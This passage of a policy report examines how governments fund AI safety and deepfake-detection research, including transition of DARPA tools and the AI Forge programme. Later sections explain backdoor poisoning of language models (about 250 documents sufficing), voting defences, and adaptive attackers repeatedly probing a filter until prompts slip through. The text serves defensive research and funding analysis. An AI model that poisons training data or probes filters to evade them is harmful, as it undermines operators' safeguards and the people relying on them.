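Canada set up the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It shares the initials CAISI with the American centre at NIST but is otherwise unconnected to it. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs the institute's programme of outside research.

Part of the money goes through Britain's Alignment Project, where CIFAR's programme funds four Canadian researchers. The two at the Alberta institute Amii (2026) each receive C$165,000 for a year, with an option for a second year. One of them, Bei Jiang, studies language model failures that are too rare for ordinary tests to catch, using statistics from other fields that deal with rare events. Flood engineers, for example, may have only 50 years of river records, but they can fit a curve to the highest levels and estimate how bad a once-in-200-years flood would be. The method could suit AI if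 severe failures resemble milder ones. It would reveal little about a planted Trojan, which causes no smaller errors beforehand.

CIFAR also supports a team of computer scientists and legal scholars who study synthetic evidence in courts and have built a collection for testing detectors. The legal scholars are there to shape the research from the start, because judges need to know what a detector's score means and how often the detector is wrong.

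### Asia's mix of institutes and projects

Singapore has concentrated its effort in the Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety, which opened in 2024 with S$50 million to develop tools against harmful content, including deepfakes. In 2021, the national programme AI Singapore had run a contest, the Trusted Media Challenge, and it published a dataset of 4,380 fake and 2,563 real videos, many with Asian faces and voices, which were scarce in Western collections.

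The Japan Science and Technology Agency funded work on fake media at the National Institute of Informatics. In 2021 the institute released SYNTHETIQ VISION, a program for detecting synthetic faces in video, and made it available to companies for use in their own services. South Korea's police introduced detection software before the parliamentary election of April 2024. Officials put its accuracy at about 80 per cent and treated its results as leads for investigators. Its developers had trained it largely on Korean faces because Western datasets contained few.

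India funds separate projects through its national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission. In 2025 it chose several on deepfakes, including a detection system from the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) in Jodhpur and Madras and a detector for cloned voices from IIT Kharagpur. Imported tools cannot easily replace local research because India has many languages, and a voice detector trained on English may perform poorly in most of them.

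In the early 2020s, China's National Natural Science Foundation began funding interpretability through a research plan for "explainable and generalisable" AI. The plan supports research on why deep learning succeeds, methods that combine data with knowledge, and applications in the sciences. It treats explanation as a scientific problem, whereas DARPA's XAI programme began with the practical problem of an analyst who must decide whether to believe an alert. A plan that begins with theory can run for longer without practical results, and its success is harder to measure.

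### An international pledge of $11 million

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 20 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. At the launch, NIST listed more than $11 million in pledges from governments and foundations towards the network's joint research agenda on synthetic content.

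| Funder | US$ million |
|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | 3.80 |
| Knight Foundation | 3.00 |
| South Korea, per year for four years | 1.80 |
| Australia, per year | 1.42 |
| AI Safety Fund | 1.00 |
| Omidyar Network | 0.25 |
| **Total, with one year of the annual sums** | **11.27** |

Counting all four years of South Korea's funding would raise the total to almost $17 million. The largest item, USAID's $3.8 million, was for safe AI in the countries it helped, and research on synthetic content was only one of the permitted uses.

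The agenda covered the security of existing watermarks and provenance records, possible replacements for them, and ways to stop models from producing harmful content. It also invited social scientists to contribute. The network had no joint fund or common call for proposals, and each funder was to decide how to spend its own money.

The American part lost its host agency when the Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and foundations had set up, invited proposals on synthetic content. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, then listed 11 projects receiving more than $5 million in total. The project titles cover biological threats, cyberattacks and the behaviour of AI agents, but none mentions synthetic content. The organisation that managed the fund began to close down in June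 2025, and the Forum took over the fund's management.

In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In 2026 its members met in Seoul and completed guidance for outside organisations that test AI models. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes plans for more work on AI agents and does not mention synthetic content.

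South Korea's and Australia's pledges were the most likely to survive because both governments assigned the money to an existing national institution. A pledge by six funders with no shared budget depends on each funder staying interested, and this joint agenda lost priority within about a year.

### How these designs differ from a DARPA programme

| Design | Example | How the funder chooses | Who tests the results |
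|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA programme | GARD | Reviewers judge proposals against a fixed problem | A separate evaluator, throughout |
| Contest | Britain's deepfake challenge | Organisers pick from finished entries | Organisers, then trial users |
| Consortium | vera.ai | Outside experts score a joint plan | Mostly the partners, including journalists |
| Institute grant | Alignment Project | Staff make a shortlist; reviewers and a board decide | No common test |
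| Mission agency | Safeguarded AI | The programme's leaders choose teams and may redirect the money | A central red team, since 2026 |

A contest lets the government see working software before it commits, and small companies can enter without writing a long proposal. Contests suit problems where most of the technology already exists. Contestants have little reason to explore an idea that may take three years, and if the organisers keep the scores private, as they did in Britain, the losers and the public learn little.

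Consortium funding is slow and produces a lot of paperwork, but successive grants have kept several European forensic laboratories at work. The clearest evidence of these laboratories' quality comes from tests that American organisations ran. A CERTH team had the best result in NIST's deepfake video test in 2024, and the University of Naples, another vera.ai partner, won the SAFE video contest. These results are not due to European funding alone, since DARPA had also funded the Naples group.

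Institute grants support the widest range of research. The Alignment Project could fund an economist, a physicist and a computer scientist in the same round without knowing in advance which approach would work. However, the 60 separate projects have no shared measure of success. A funder can count papers, but it will struggle to tell which of two methods for detecting lies is better unless it pays someone to test both on the same models.

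ARIA is the most similar to DARPA, with a strong director, large awards and a separate team of attackers. The main difference is that ARIA abandoned a goal more easily. DARPA changed XAI's evaluation plan and adjusted other programmes too, but TrojAI's researchers worked on their original question for years, so they could report with some authority that nobody had found a reliable way to remove a Trojan from a language model. ARIA may have avoided spending £18 million on a project that commercial models would have overtaken, but it also gave up the chance to find out whether a model trained for the purpose could have met ARIA's original safety guarantees.

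Annual sealed tests with published scores are the part of the American system that other governments have copied least. Britain's evaluation framework could fill some of that gap at modest cost, because the Home Office already has test data, willing companies and police users. The Home Office would need to publish the error rates of named detectors, including those that perform poorly, which the companies helping to build the framework may not welcome.

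## How tools from finished programmes reached users, 2021 to 2026

Published test scores help a buyer choose a tool, but someone still has to install, pay for and maintain it. DARPA and IARPA rarely do this for long, because their programmes end on a fixed date and the research teams move on to other contracts. GARD and SemaFor both finished in 2024, and IARPA published TrojAI's final report in January 2026. Some of the tools became free software, one set went to a Pentagon office, and a company won a contract to bring others to market. Outsiders can usually confirm that a tool was transferred, but it is much harder to find out whether anyone used it.

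### Why results stall after the prototype

The gap between a working prototype and a usable product is called the "valley of death". Auditors who reviewed DARPA found that buyers often want more mature technology than research agencies are willing to pay for, according to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015). For example, a research team may build a deepfake detector that scores well on test files but runs only on its own computers. A military office needs one that works on a secure network, accepts common file formats and comes with instructions and technical support. Most of that work isn't research, so the research agency has little reason to fund it, and the office hesitates to pay for a product that doesn't exist yet.

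The budget calendar makes this worse. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) that almost two years can pass between a military organisation proposing a project and receiving the money. If an Army office saw a finished detector in March 2024 and requested funds to adopt it, the money might not arrive until early 2026. By then the graduate students who wrote the software might have left, and the detector would be two years behind new generators. To have the money by March 2024, the office would have had to request it in 2022, before anyone knew whether the research would succeed.

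The Pentagon's research and engineering office, which oversees DARPA, cannot certify the budgets of the Army, Navy and Air Force, so it has no direct way to make them set money aside for DARPA's results. GAO suggested that Congress consider giving the office that authority. The office runs three programmes that pay for prototypes, with $361.4 million in fiscal 2024, but they have to serve every kind of military technology.

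Even free software costs money to maintain. An AI tool depends on other programs that keep changing, and unless someone adapts it, it will eventually fail on a new computer. A deepfake detector also needs regular retraining to keep up with new generators. Someone has to be responsible for this work, and the official who knows the tool best may already have left. The GARD and SemaFor programmes each changed managers at least once.

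### How often DARPA's results reach users

No reliable transition rate exists for the years that GAO examined most closely. In *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), GAO looked at 150 programmes that DARPA had successfully completed between fiscal 2010 and 2014. It found some successes but could not give an overall rate because DARPA had defined and recorded outcomes inconsistently.

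One disputed project dealt with the algae and barnacles that grow on ships. DARPA counted it as a transition because the work had moved on to further development, but Nextgov reported that GAO counted it as a failure because the funding had stopped. Such choices can change the transition rate considerably. Suppose ten programmes end, and two of their results enter military service, four go to another office for development, and four are not taken up. The rate is 60 per cent if every handover counts, but it falls to 30 per cent if three of the four development projects then lose their funding and are counted as failures.

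An earlier GAO review covered Pentagon programmes that exist specifically to move technology into use. On average, they reported success for over 70 per cent of their projects. About a quarter of the projects had gone to organisations such as test centres for more development. In a separate review of the Pentagon's Rapid Innovation Program, GAO found that half of 44 completed projects had reached acquisition programmes or other users. Neither success rate is a good guide to DARPA, which takes on problems at a much earlier stage.

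GAO studied a random sample of ten DARPA programmes and identified four factors that helped technologies reach users. The two most important were military or commercial demand for the technology and a link to a field in which DARPA had a lasting interest. Officials could generally see both when a programme began. The other two, cooperation with a future user and success in meeting clear technical goals, appeared only once work was under way. Ten cases are too few to measure how much each factor matters, and demand is easier to recognise after a buyer has appeared. Still, the finding suggests that an agency can judge a tool's prospects before it pays for the research.

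GAO also criticised DARPA for leaving transition to its programme managers, giving them little training in it, and not regularly checking their plans during reviews. DARPA mostly stayed out of the Pentagon's own transition schemes, whose requirements it found hard to meet within a typical programme of three to five years. GAO recommended regular checks of transition plans, more training and wider publication of technical data. The Pentagon declined all three recommendations, and GAO closed them as "not implemented". Officials replied that DARPA's director already discussed transition throughout a programme, that an office had helped managers with it since 2013, and that training worked best when it suited the individual programme.

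DARPA's defenders reasonably argue that its job is to show what is possible. If every project found a buyer, the agency would probably be choosing problems that were too easy. This is a good defence of projects that fail because the idea was wrong, but a less convincing one when the research succeeds and the tool disappears because nobody budgeted for it.

The Pentagon has since tried to improve its records. A transition had generally meant adding a technology to a Pentagon acquisition programme. In August 2022 three under secretaries agreed that it could also include fielding a new capability or bringing a technology into use in industry or at another agency. The wider definition suits AI tools, which often spread as software and seldom become separate weapons. Publishing code would still not be enough, because the definition requires use. A group set up in February 2024 to track transitions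 was still working in August 2025, according to GAO.

### Telling use from availability

A public download link proves only that people can get a tool. Download counts are better evidence of use but can mislead, because many software teams have servers that reinstall every library each time they test a change. A server that does this 50 times a day adds more than 18,000 downloads a year for a single team. Recent updates show that someone maintains the code, and a contract shows that someone will pay for work on it. The best evidence of use is a named office's account of a decision it made with the tool's help.

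The table applies these distinctions to the main outputs of the three programmes and, for comparison, to a detector that the Pentagon commissioned from Hive, a commercial AI company.

| Output | Receiver and date | Money for the handover | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARD's testbed, data and tools | Anyone, December 2021 | Part of the programme | Available |
| GARD's defences | Pentagon's AI office, by March 2024 | Not announced | Delivered |
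| SemaFor's software catalogue | Researchers and companies, March 2024 | Not announced | Available |
| SemaFor's AI FORCE contest | Digital Safety Research Institute, March 2025 | No federal payment under this kind of agreement | New organiser |
| SemaFor's detection tools | Aptima, May 2025 | Undisclosed | Contract to find markets |
| TrojAI's models and leaderboard | Researchers, from 2020 | Part of the programme | Used in research |
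| Hive's detector | Defense Innovation Unit, December 2024 | $2.4 million over two years | Contract for a prototype |

### GARD's tools and IBM's HEART

GARD's tools went to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which was created in 2022 to speed up the military's adoption of AI. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, Matt Turek called the office a natural partner because other parts of the department can go there for tools and advice. The transfer gives the tools a possible owner without tying them to a single weapon that might lose its funding. However, Turek did not name any system that the tools had protected.

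The clearest sign that the AI office took up this kind of software is HEART, a version of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. GARD's testbed used the Toolbox, which is a library of attacks and defences. According to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, a presenter's page for the DATAWorks conference, IBM made HEART with the office's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a programme that develops software for testing military AI. IBM designed HEART around uses such as drones and surveillance.

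Military testers have good reason to want their own version, because a tank in a drone photograph may fill only a few dozen pixels, and its appearance changes with the drone's height and angle. If an attack fools a model on close-up pictures of animals, that is weak evidence that the drone would fail to detect the tank. IBM also followed common open-source standards, which should make HEART easier to use alongside tools that test other properties of the same model.

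HEART is stronger evidence of adoption than a download count because a defence office worked with a company to adapt the software to the office's needs. That collaboration does not show that a tester ever used HEART to find a fault or delayed a weapon because of one.

IBM started the original toolbox, so DARPA deserves only part of the credit. IBM's role may also be one reason the toolbox lasted. A company with its own uses for a library can keep working on it when a government contract ends, and other users can add new attacks as researchers publish them. Armory, the testbed, was more vulnerable because it began as a tool for DARPA's own evaluations.

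### A catalogue, a contest and a contract

DARPA tried several ways of getting SemaFor's tools to users. On 14 March 2024 it announced that its deepfake defences were ready for other organisations to use. It said MediFor and SemaFor had produced "hundreds of analytics and methods" and published a catalogue of the open-source ones, promising to add others as they matured. GAO had recommended something similar in 2015, when it asked for more technical data on completed programmes. The Pentagon had refused to make publication compulsory, so the people running each programme still decided whether to publish.

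A catalogue is a cheap way to reach other researchers, who can copy a method, test it and improve it. It works less well for a newsroom or a small police force, because each tool comes from a different research team and may need a programmer to install it and a specialist to interpret the score. Somebody else still had to build a product as convenient as Europe's browser plug-in for journalists from the tools in SemaFor's catalogue.

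DARPA made its second arrangement in March 2025, about six months after SemaFor ended. The Digital Safety Research Institute took over the AI FORCE contest under a cooperative research and development agreement. DARPA considered the institute a good fit because it usually tests products.

Open testing continued after the handover in the institute's SAFE contests. These are good evidence that the institute adopted SemaFor's approach to testing, but not that anybody used SemaFor's detectors, since most entrants entered their own.

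The third route was commercial. In May 2025 DARPA's Commercial Strategy Office gave Aptima, which already worked on SemaFor, a contract to find markets for the programme's tools and develop prototypes for use outside military and classified settings. Biometric Update describes Aptima as SemaFor's test and evaluation lead. In 2021 DARPA had named PAR Government Systems to do the evaluations, so Aptima may have shared that work or taken it over later.

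A company that worked on testing is a useful choice because it should know which detectors failed and on what kind of file. But it would have a conflict of interest if it later published scores for products it helps to sell, so the solution is to have someone else run those tests.

Biometric Update mentions newsrooms, social media companies and election officials as customers Aptima could seek, and browser extensions as a product it could offer. The announcement gave no price for the contract and named no customer, so it shows only that DARPA was willing to pay someone to look for buyers. The search began eight months after SemaFor ended, which is a long time for tools that depend on recent examples of fakes.

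DARPA also said in March 2025 that it had been moving SemaFor technology into the US government since the programme ended, but it did not name the agencies, so outsiders cannot verify this. The lack of a publicly known customer does not prove that the tools are unused, because some agencies may keep their choice of detector secret so that forgers cannot practise against it.

### TrojAI's data outlasts its detectors

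Fewer outsiders took part in TrojAI than IARPA had hoped, but Reese and colleagues found that its public datasets helped researchers around the world develop new methods. That counts as use, even though no agency screened a model as a result. Training hundreds of clean and sabotaged models takes a lot of computing, so a university group that can download them, already labelled as clean or sabotaged, can spend its time on a new detector.

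The detectors themselves are harder to pass on, because many need a large labelled collection of similar models. Late in the programme, teams turned to methods that need less data. One of the most successful trains several "student" models to imitate the suspicious one, then compares the size of their weights with the original's. A sabotaged original tends to differ from its students in a way a statistical test can detect. A buyer with a single model could use this method, although training the students takes time and computing power.

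Reese and colleagues discuss the programme's commercial and governmental impact in terms of the harm a Trojan could cause, such as power cuts or battlefield deaths. They do not name any company or agency that checks its models with a TrojAI detector.

Weak demand may explain the tools' limited uptake better than weak technology. TrojAI's researchers found no coordinated attack on widely used models, and an office with a limited budget will usually spend it on threats it has already met. Reese and colleagues recommended that organisations set up a dedicated red team or a certification body to test AI models before critical use. If an agency made such tests compulsory, it would create demand, because the testers would need detectors and a budget to maintain them.

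### The Pentagon goes shopping

In June 2024, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military, asked companies for software that could detect deepfakes and trace their source. DARPA had announced three months earlier that its own deepfake tools were ready, and its SemaFor programme was still running.

DefenseScoop's *Why DIU is looking to speedily buy deepfake-detection technology* (2024) raises the question of whether the department now preferred to buy such tools rather than make them. A DIU spokesperson said that its work complemented DARPA's and cited "the maturity of the market" as the reason for looking at commercial products. The spokesperson pointed to a company whose voice-checking product had just won a contest for security start-ups.

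DIU announced on 5 December that it had chosen Hive, just over five months after proposals closed on 27 June. Perez reported in *Pentagon to Prototype Deepfake Detection Tech* that Hive would receive $2.4 million over two years to develop a prototype, but confused the firm with a smart-home company in London. Biometric Update's *DoD awards contract for deepfake detection to Hive* correctly places it in San Francisco.

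Hive said that its detectors would support the intelligence community and run offline on the customer's own computers. Offline use matters because analysts cannot upload secret videos to a company's website. However, an offline detector does not update itself, so someone has to bring in and check each new version. If that happens only twice a year, the software could be up to six months behind the generators whose output it is meant to detect.

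Hive says it checks billions of items a month for companies such as Reddit. Unlike a finished research programme, it therefore sees new kinds of fake early and has paying customers to cover the cost of retraining. The Pentagon can benefit from that work without funding all of it. A government user of SemaFor's tools would have had to pay for their upkeep or find someone else who would.

Hive's $2.4 million price is less than 3 per cent of what DARPA spent on MediFor, but this is weak evidence that the public research was unnecessary. The price does not include the private investment behind Hive's existing detectors or the published research that any firm in the field can use. When MediFor began in 2016, DIU could not have bought a mature deepfake detector. Public money can start a field that companies later take over, although nothing Hive or DIU has announced shows that this product used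 DARPA's work.

Companies also show their products to the military through competitions. In March 2025, PeakMetrics and Reality Defender (2025) announced that they won a challenge run by DIU and Japan's defence ministry. Their joint system combines deepfake detection with software that tracks how stories spread online. The win shows that a demonstration impressed the judges, but it is weaker evidence of adoption than an order would be.

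DIU's request shows that military demand existed, which GAO considered among the most important factors, so a lack of interest cannot explain why SemaFor's detectors have no publicly named customer. The more likely causes are that the detectors needed further engineering and had no permanent owner. Companies are well placed to solve both problems when many customers want the same product.

Hive's contract is also only for a prototype, which the agency can drop when the initial two-year term ends around December 2026. A larger follow-on order would be the strongest public sign so far that a US defence agency found a deepfake detector worth keeping.

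## United States funding is redirected, 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon could buy a detector from Hive because private customers had already created a market for one. Research on problems without such a market still depends on public money, which a new US administration began to redirect in 2025. NSF ended grants on misinformation, the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute and changed its purpose, and the White House asked for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness. DARPA and NSF announced that programme, AI Forge, on 1 June 2026.

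### Grants that ended early

In April 2025, NSF began terminating grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, including research on misinformation and disinformation. It cited a January presidential order on free speech and said it would not support work against misinformation if that work could infringe Americans' right to speak.

Before 2025, researchers who wanted money for deepfake detectors had good reason to describe them as a defence against misinformation. That description could now count against them, although a detector estimates whether a machine made a recording and does not judge whether an opinion is acceptable. The free-speech concern has some force when research is about which posts a platform should suppress, or when software tries to judge intent, as in DARPA's SemaFor, but very little when software checks whether someone cloned a voice.

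Ending a grant early also wastes some of the money already spent. Suppose a university has a four-year, $600,000 NSF grant to record genuine and cloned voices and then train a detector on them. If NSF ends the grant after two years, it saves about $300,000. The university has the recordings but nobody to train the detector, and the student who made the recordings needs a new project.

### From safety institute to CAISI

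The previous administration had set up NIST's AI Safety Institute to study and test the most advanced models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented the change as a move away from regulation and towards helping American companies, with national security as the main reason for testing their models.

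The centre continued to test AI models after its name changed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the centre's attention to security flaws and its plan to evaluate both American and foreign models. The group's president, Brad Carson, said Congress now had to give the centre enough money and authority. A year later the centre had new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). These built on earlier partnerships, which the centre had renegotiated to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions.

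CAISI's priorities are broader than security. In March, NIST (2026) listed five, which include spreading AI through the American economy, tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries, but not interpretability.

The centre changed its name again in the autumn. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that federal agencies must now write "super intelligence", or "SI", in official documents and communications. NIST accordingly titles the centre's official page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but still uses the name CAISI for the centre's work before the order.

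The duties on that page include looking for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in foreign models, the problem that IARPA's TrojAI programme studied. CAISI has also assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The centre limits its work on dangerous capabilities to "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. That keeps a small organisation focused, but someone usually has to do research before a risk can be demonstrated. CAISI is mainly a tester, so that research has to come from elsewhere.

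### What the White House asked for and what Congress gave

For fiscal 2026 the White House requested about $3.9 billion for NSF, less than half the agency's budget for the previous year. Congress appropriated about $8.75 billion.

The request would also have cut federal AI research by a third from the 2025 estimate, according to the National Science and Technology Council, although the administration had described AI as a priority. NSF's AI research funding would have fallen by 42 per cent, DARPA's by 25 per cent and NIST's by less than 3 per cent. These figures contradict the earlier outline of the President's budget, which Americans for Responsible Innovation said, when the Commerce Department created CAISI, proposed maintaining funding for AI research. The council's tables list only agencies, so they give no separate figure for CAISI.

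Congress's refusal limited the damage, but the request could still do harm because NSF had to plan without knowing, until January 2026, whether its budget would be $3.9 billion or more than twice that. A careful official facing that uncertainty puts off new awards, especially those that commit money for several years. The President's request for 2027 again proposed research cuts, so NSF had to plan for a second year with the same uncertainty.

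### One sentence in the AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of policies for federal agencies. On page 9, it called for a technology programme, led by DARPA with CAISI and NSF, "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". It also called for a forensic benchmark for deepfake detectors. A policy document cannot provide money, so the agencies had to fund this work from their budgets.

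DARPA and NSF took more than ten months to announce the programme. In January 2026 they held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. The participants agreed on 15 research problems, five in each of the plan's three fields, and DARPA published the list on 1 June. Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge, argued that some high-risk research is hard to do without both the companies' enormous models and the patient, specialised work of universities. NSF added that the intelligence agencies would supply practical uses for the results.

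On the same day, DARPA asked universities to describe what they could contribute and gave them three weeks to respond (DARPA, 2026). It later counted nearly 130 responses, which it took as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand". The count is weaker evidence than DARPA suggests, because answering the eight-page questionnaire took a university only a few days. Universities also had a strong reason to answer after a year in which NSF had cancelled grants and faced a cut of more than half.

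### How a university gets the money

AI Forge funds university research projects of up to a year, which it calls Project Ventures. Each winning university receives a subcontract from Riverside Research, the non-profit organisation that administers the programme, rather than an award directly from DARPA. GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, describes the procedure in *About AI Forge*.

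A university first joins the forum, which does not require an existing federal contract. Riverside then sends the members a call for abstracts. An abstract has at most five pages, plus attachments such as a cost estimate, the researchers' CVs and a letter of endorsement from the university. Riverside passes the abstracts to a governing council, which picks some of the teams for a pitch day. The teams present their ideas, in person if possible and at their university's expense, and the council chooses the winners. Riverside negotiates the subcontracts. After 12 months, each team demonstrates its results to the council. A new call should follow about every six months.

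DARPA wanted to move quickly. Its June questionnaire, *AI Forge Program* (2026), asked every university whether it had ever signed a subcontract with government terms within 30 days of selection and, if not, which terms had caused the delay.

The rules for the first cycle differ a good deal from those of GARD, DARPA's earlier robustness programme.

| | GARD, 2019 call | AI Forge, first cycle, 2026 |
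|---|---|---|
| Who could lead a team | Companies and universities | US universities and military academies |
| Application | Technical volume of up to 25 pages | Abstract of up to 5 pages, then a pitch |
| Length | 48 months in three phases | 12 months |
| Rights in the results | Performer owned them; government could use them | Permissive open-source licence expected |
| Who judged the results | Separate government evaluator, twice a year | Governing council, at a final demonstration |

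DARPA had told universities in June to expect awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more, but the cap for the first cycle was $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads. Computing was funded separately, with no fixed ceiling. Applicants had to estimate the cost of the cloud computing or access to commercial models they would need and leave it out of the main budget. A project that trains or probes large models could therefore be worth considerably more than $1.5 million.

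Each university may submit one abstract per cycle, on one of the challenges. If it submits two, the council will consider only the first that meets the rules. The limit reduces the number of abstracts to review and allows Capitol Technology University as many as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A university with one strong group in interpretability and another in robustness has to choose between them before any outside expert has seen either idea. The group that is not chosen can still join a team led by another university, because that does not count toward the limit.

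Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign researchers may take part, even as technical lead, but each needs government approval before the pitch stage. Permanent residents must fill in the same forms as other foreign researchers. A large share of doctoral students and young professors in American computer science come from abroad, so the restriction on leaders will exclude some of the best candidates. DARPA has security reasons for wanting to know who works on a military problem, but those reasons are weaker here than for most defence work because all the projects must count as fundamental research and the teams are expected to give their results away.

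AI Forge encourages teams to release their code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software and grants rights to the contributors' patents in it. A team can use a similar licence if the government agrees.

### Finding the cause inside a model

The first interpretability challenge is to show which mechanism inside a model caused a decision and then predict what that mechanism will do next.

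Suppose a language model sorts messages for a military headquarters and marks a colonel's report of a fuel shortage as urgent. A correlational method might find that an internal feature linked to the word "fuel" was active at the time. That does not prove the feature affected the label, because the model could have been responding to the colonel's rank.

A method called activation patching can separate the two. The researcher writes a second message that is identical except that it comes from a private, and runs the model on both. The researcher then runs the second message again, but replaces the internal state of one component with its state from the colonel's message. If the component carries the information that made the difference, the model's answer should move towards "urgent":

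share of the effect = (patched score − private's score) ÷ (colonel's score − private's score)

If the model gives the colonel's message an urgency of 0.9 and the private's 0.3, and the patched run gives 0.75, the patch reproduces 0.45 of the 0.6 gap, or 75 per cent. The model is sorting largely by rank, and the researcher knows where in the model this happens.

DARPA wants researchers to make such methods work outside the laboratory, where they mostly work on small, simple examples. One difficulty is that some behaviour appears only when two components act together, and a model with 10,000 components has about 50 million pairs. Another is that models often have spare routes for the same information. If two components each carry the sender's rank, removing either one may change nothing, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither is involved.

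The demand for prediction is the most useful part of the challenge because it gives researchers a way to find out that an explanation is wrong, which XAI lacked. If the model really sorts messages by rank, it should also mark a colonel's message about the lunch menu as urgent. A researcher can write a hundred such messages, predict the results and count the errors. DARPA also wants to know how a mechanism behaves under stress and whether it changes while the system is in use. A second application is scientific. A model trained on chemical data, for example, may have learned a pattern that no chemist knows, and the same tools might extract it.

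### Tracing a failure from outside

An agency that rents a model over a network cannot do any of this, because it sees only the model's inputs and outputs. The second interpretability challenge is for such agencies. It concerns failures of AI agents, systems that carry out a long series of actions on their own, when the failure was caused by something much earlier in the series.

An agent that orders spare parts might read an out-of-date list of bases at step 12 and make incorrect notes from it. At step 400, reasoning correctly from those notes, it would send helicopter rotors to the wrong base. Anyone who examined only the last few steps would find nothing unusual.

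If someone has saved the state of the agent and its surroundings at every step, an investigator can restart from the middle. If the rotors still go astray from step 200 onwards, the cause was already present. The investigator then restarts from step 100, and keeps halving the range. Nine restarts are enough for 400 steps. In practice, each restart needs repeating because an agent may act differently on every run. Running each one 30 times brings the total to 270. At the end, the investigator replaces the old list with a correct one. If the failure rate drops from 80 per cent to 5, the old list was almost certainly the cause.

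The method assumes that a failure has one main cause and that the investigator can reset the world. An investigator can return a simulated warehouse to step 100, but not a real one. A failure that needed both the old list and a badly worded instruction will not show up as a single clear jump. DARPA wants software that continuously monitors agents, detects failures that matter and keeps records nobody can alter unnoticed. The records are the easiest part. If each log entry includes a short code calculated from the previous entry, changing step 12 would invalidate every code that follows.

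The case for public funding is stronger for this challenge than for the previous one. Customers have a great need for methods that work from outside a model, whereas the company that built it can look inside and needs them less. The company may also not want its customers to have these methods, since a good record of what went wrong can help establish who should pay.

### Training on data that nobody can check

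TrojAI did not solve how to remove backdoors from language models. In the first robustness challenge, DARPA assumes that some poisoned data will get into the training set and asks how to train a model so that this data does limited harm.

The assumption is realistic. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Many people had expected an attacker to need to poison a fixed share of the training data, which would have made large models harder to attack.

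A developer can put a firm limit on the damage by splitting the training data into 1,000 parts, training a separate model on each and having the models vote. A poisoned file lands in only one part, so it can change only one vote. Suppose that 620 models label a picture a stop sign, 300 label it a speed limit and 80 label it something else. Switching one vote from stop sign to speed limit cuts the lead of 320 by two, so an attacker would need at least 160 poisoned files to produce a tie. With fewer, the answer cannot change, whatever the files contain.

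This works for small image models but not for large language models. A developer cannot afford to train 1,000 of them, and each would be poor because it had seen only a thousandth of the text. Even then, the guarantee in this example would cover fewer than 250 poisoned documents. DARPA is asking for a defence with the same kind of proof at a tolerable cost, along with new training methods and behaviour tests that reveal a backdoor when nobody can find the data that caused it. It wants applicants to state which attacker they are defending against, because poison in the first, general stage of training may need a different defence from poison in the last.

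A buyer who wants to know how many poisoned files a model can tolerate needs a figure that someone else can check, and no developer of a large language model can currently provide one.

### Attacks at machine speed

Most of GARD's tests pitted a defence against a prepared attack. The second robustness challenge concerns attackers that keep trying and learn from each attempt, especially AI systems, which DARPA expects to make thousands of attempts a second.

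At that rate, a very good fixed defence does not last long. Suppose a filter stops all but one in 100,000 malicious prompts, and an attacker sends 1,000 a second. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 45 per cent after a minute and 95 per cent after five. A real attacker would do better, because they would learn something about the filter from each refusal.

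If the system detects the probing and limits the user to ten prompts a minute, the attempts that took five minutes would take almost three weeks. An attacker with 1,000 stolen accounts would still need only half an hour, so the defence also has to recognise that the accounts are working together. DARPA aims to make attacks harder while keeping the system usable, and does not expect the defence to stop every attack.

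Such defences tend to fail on usability. If 5,000 people use a system during an operation and the defence wrongly locks out 1 per cent of them, 50 people lose tools they need. DARPA therefore wants the response to match the risk. A user with a slightly odd pattern of questions might have to confirm their identity, while one who seems to be testing what the filter blocks loses access to sensitive functions. The programme has a separate challenge on benchmarks that officials could rely on when they certify a system.

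The programme's third field, AI control, covers ways to keep a system within the limits its operators set and to correct or stop it when it exceeds them.

### Fifteen challenges become nine

DARPA had promised to revise the list every six months, and a second version was out by October 2026. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* shows that the new list has nine challenges instead of 15 and a fourth field, AI assurance.

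| Field | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 | 2: predict failures as they emerge; establish what caused them |
| Control | 5 | 3 |
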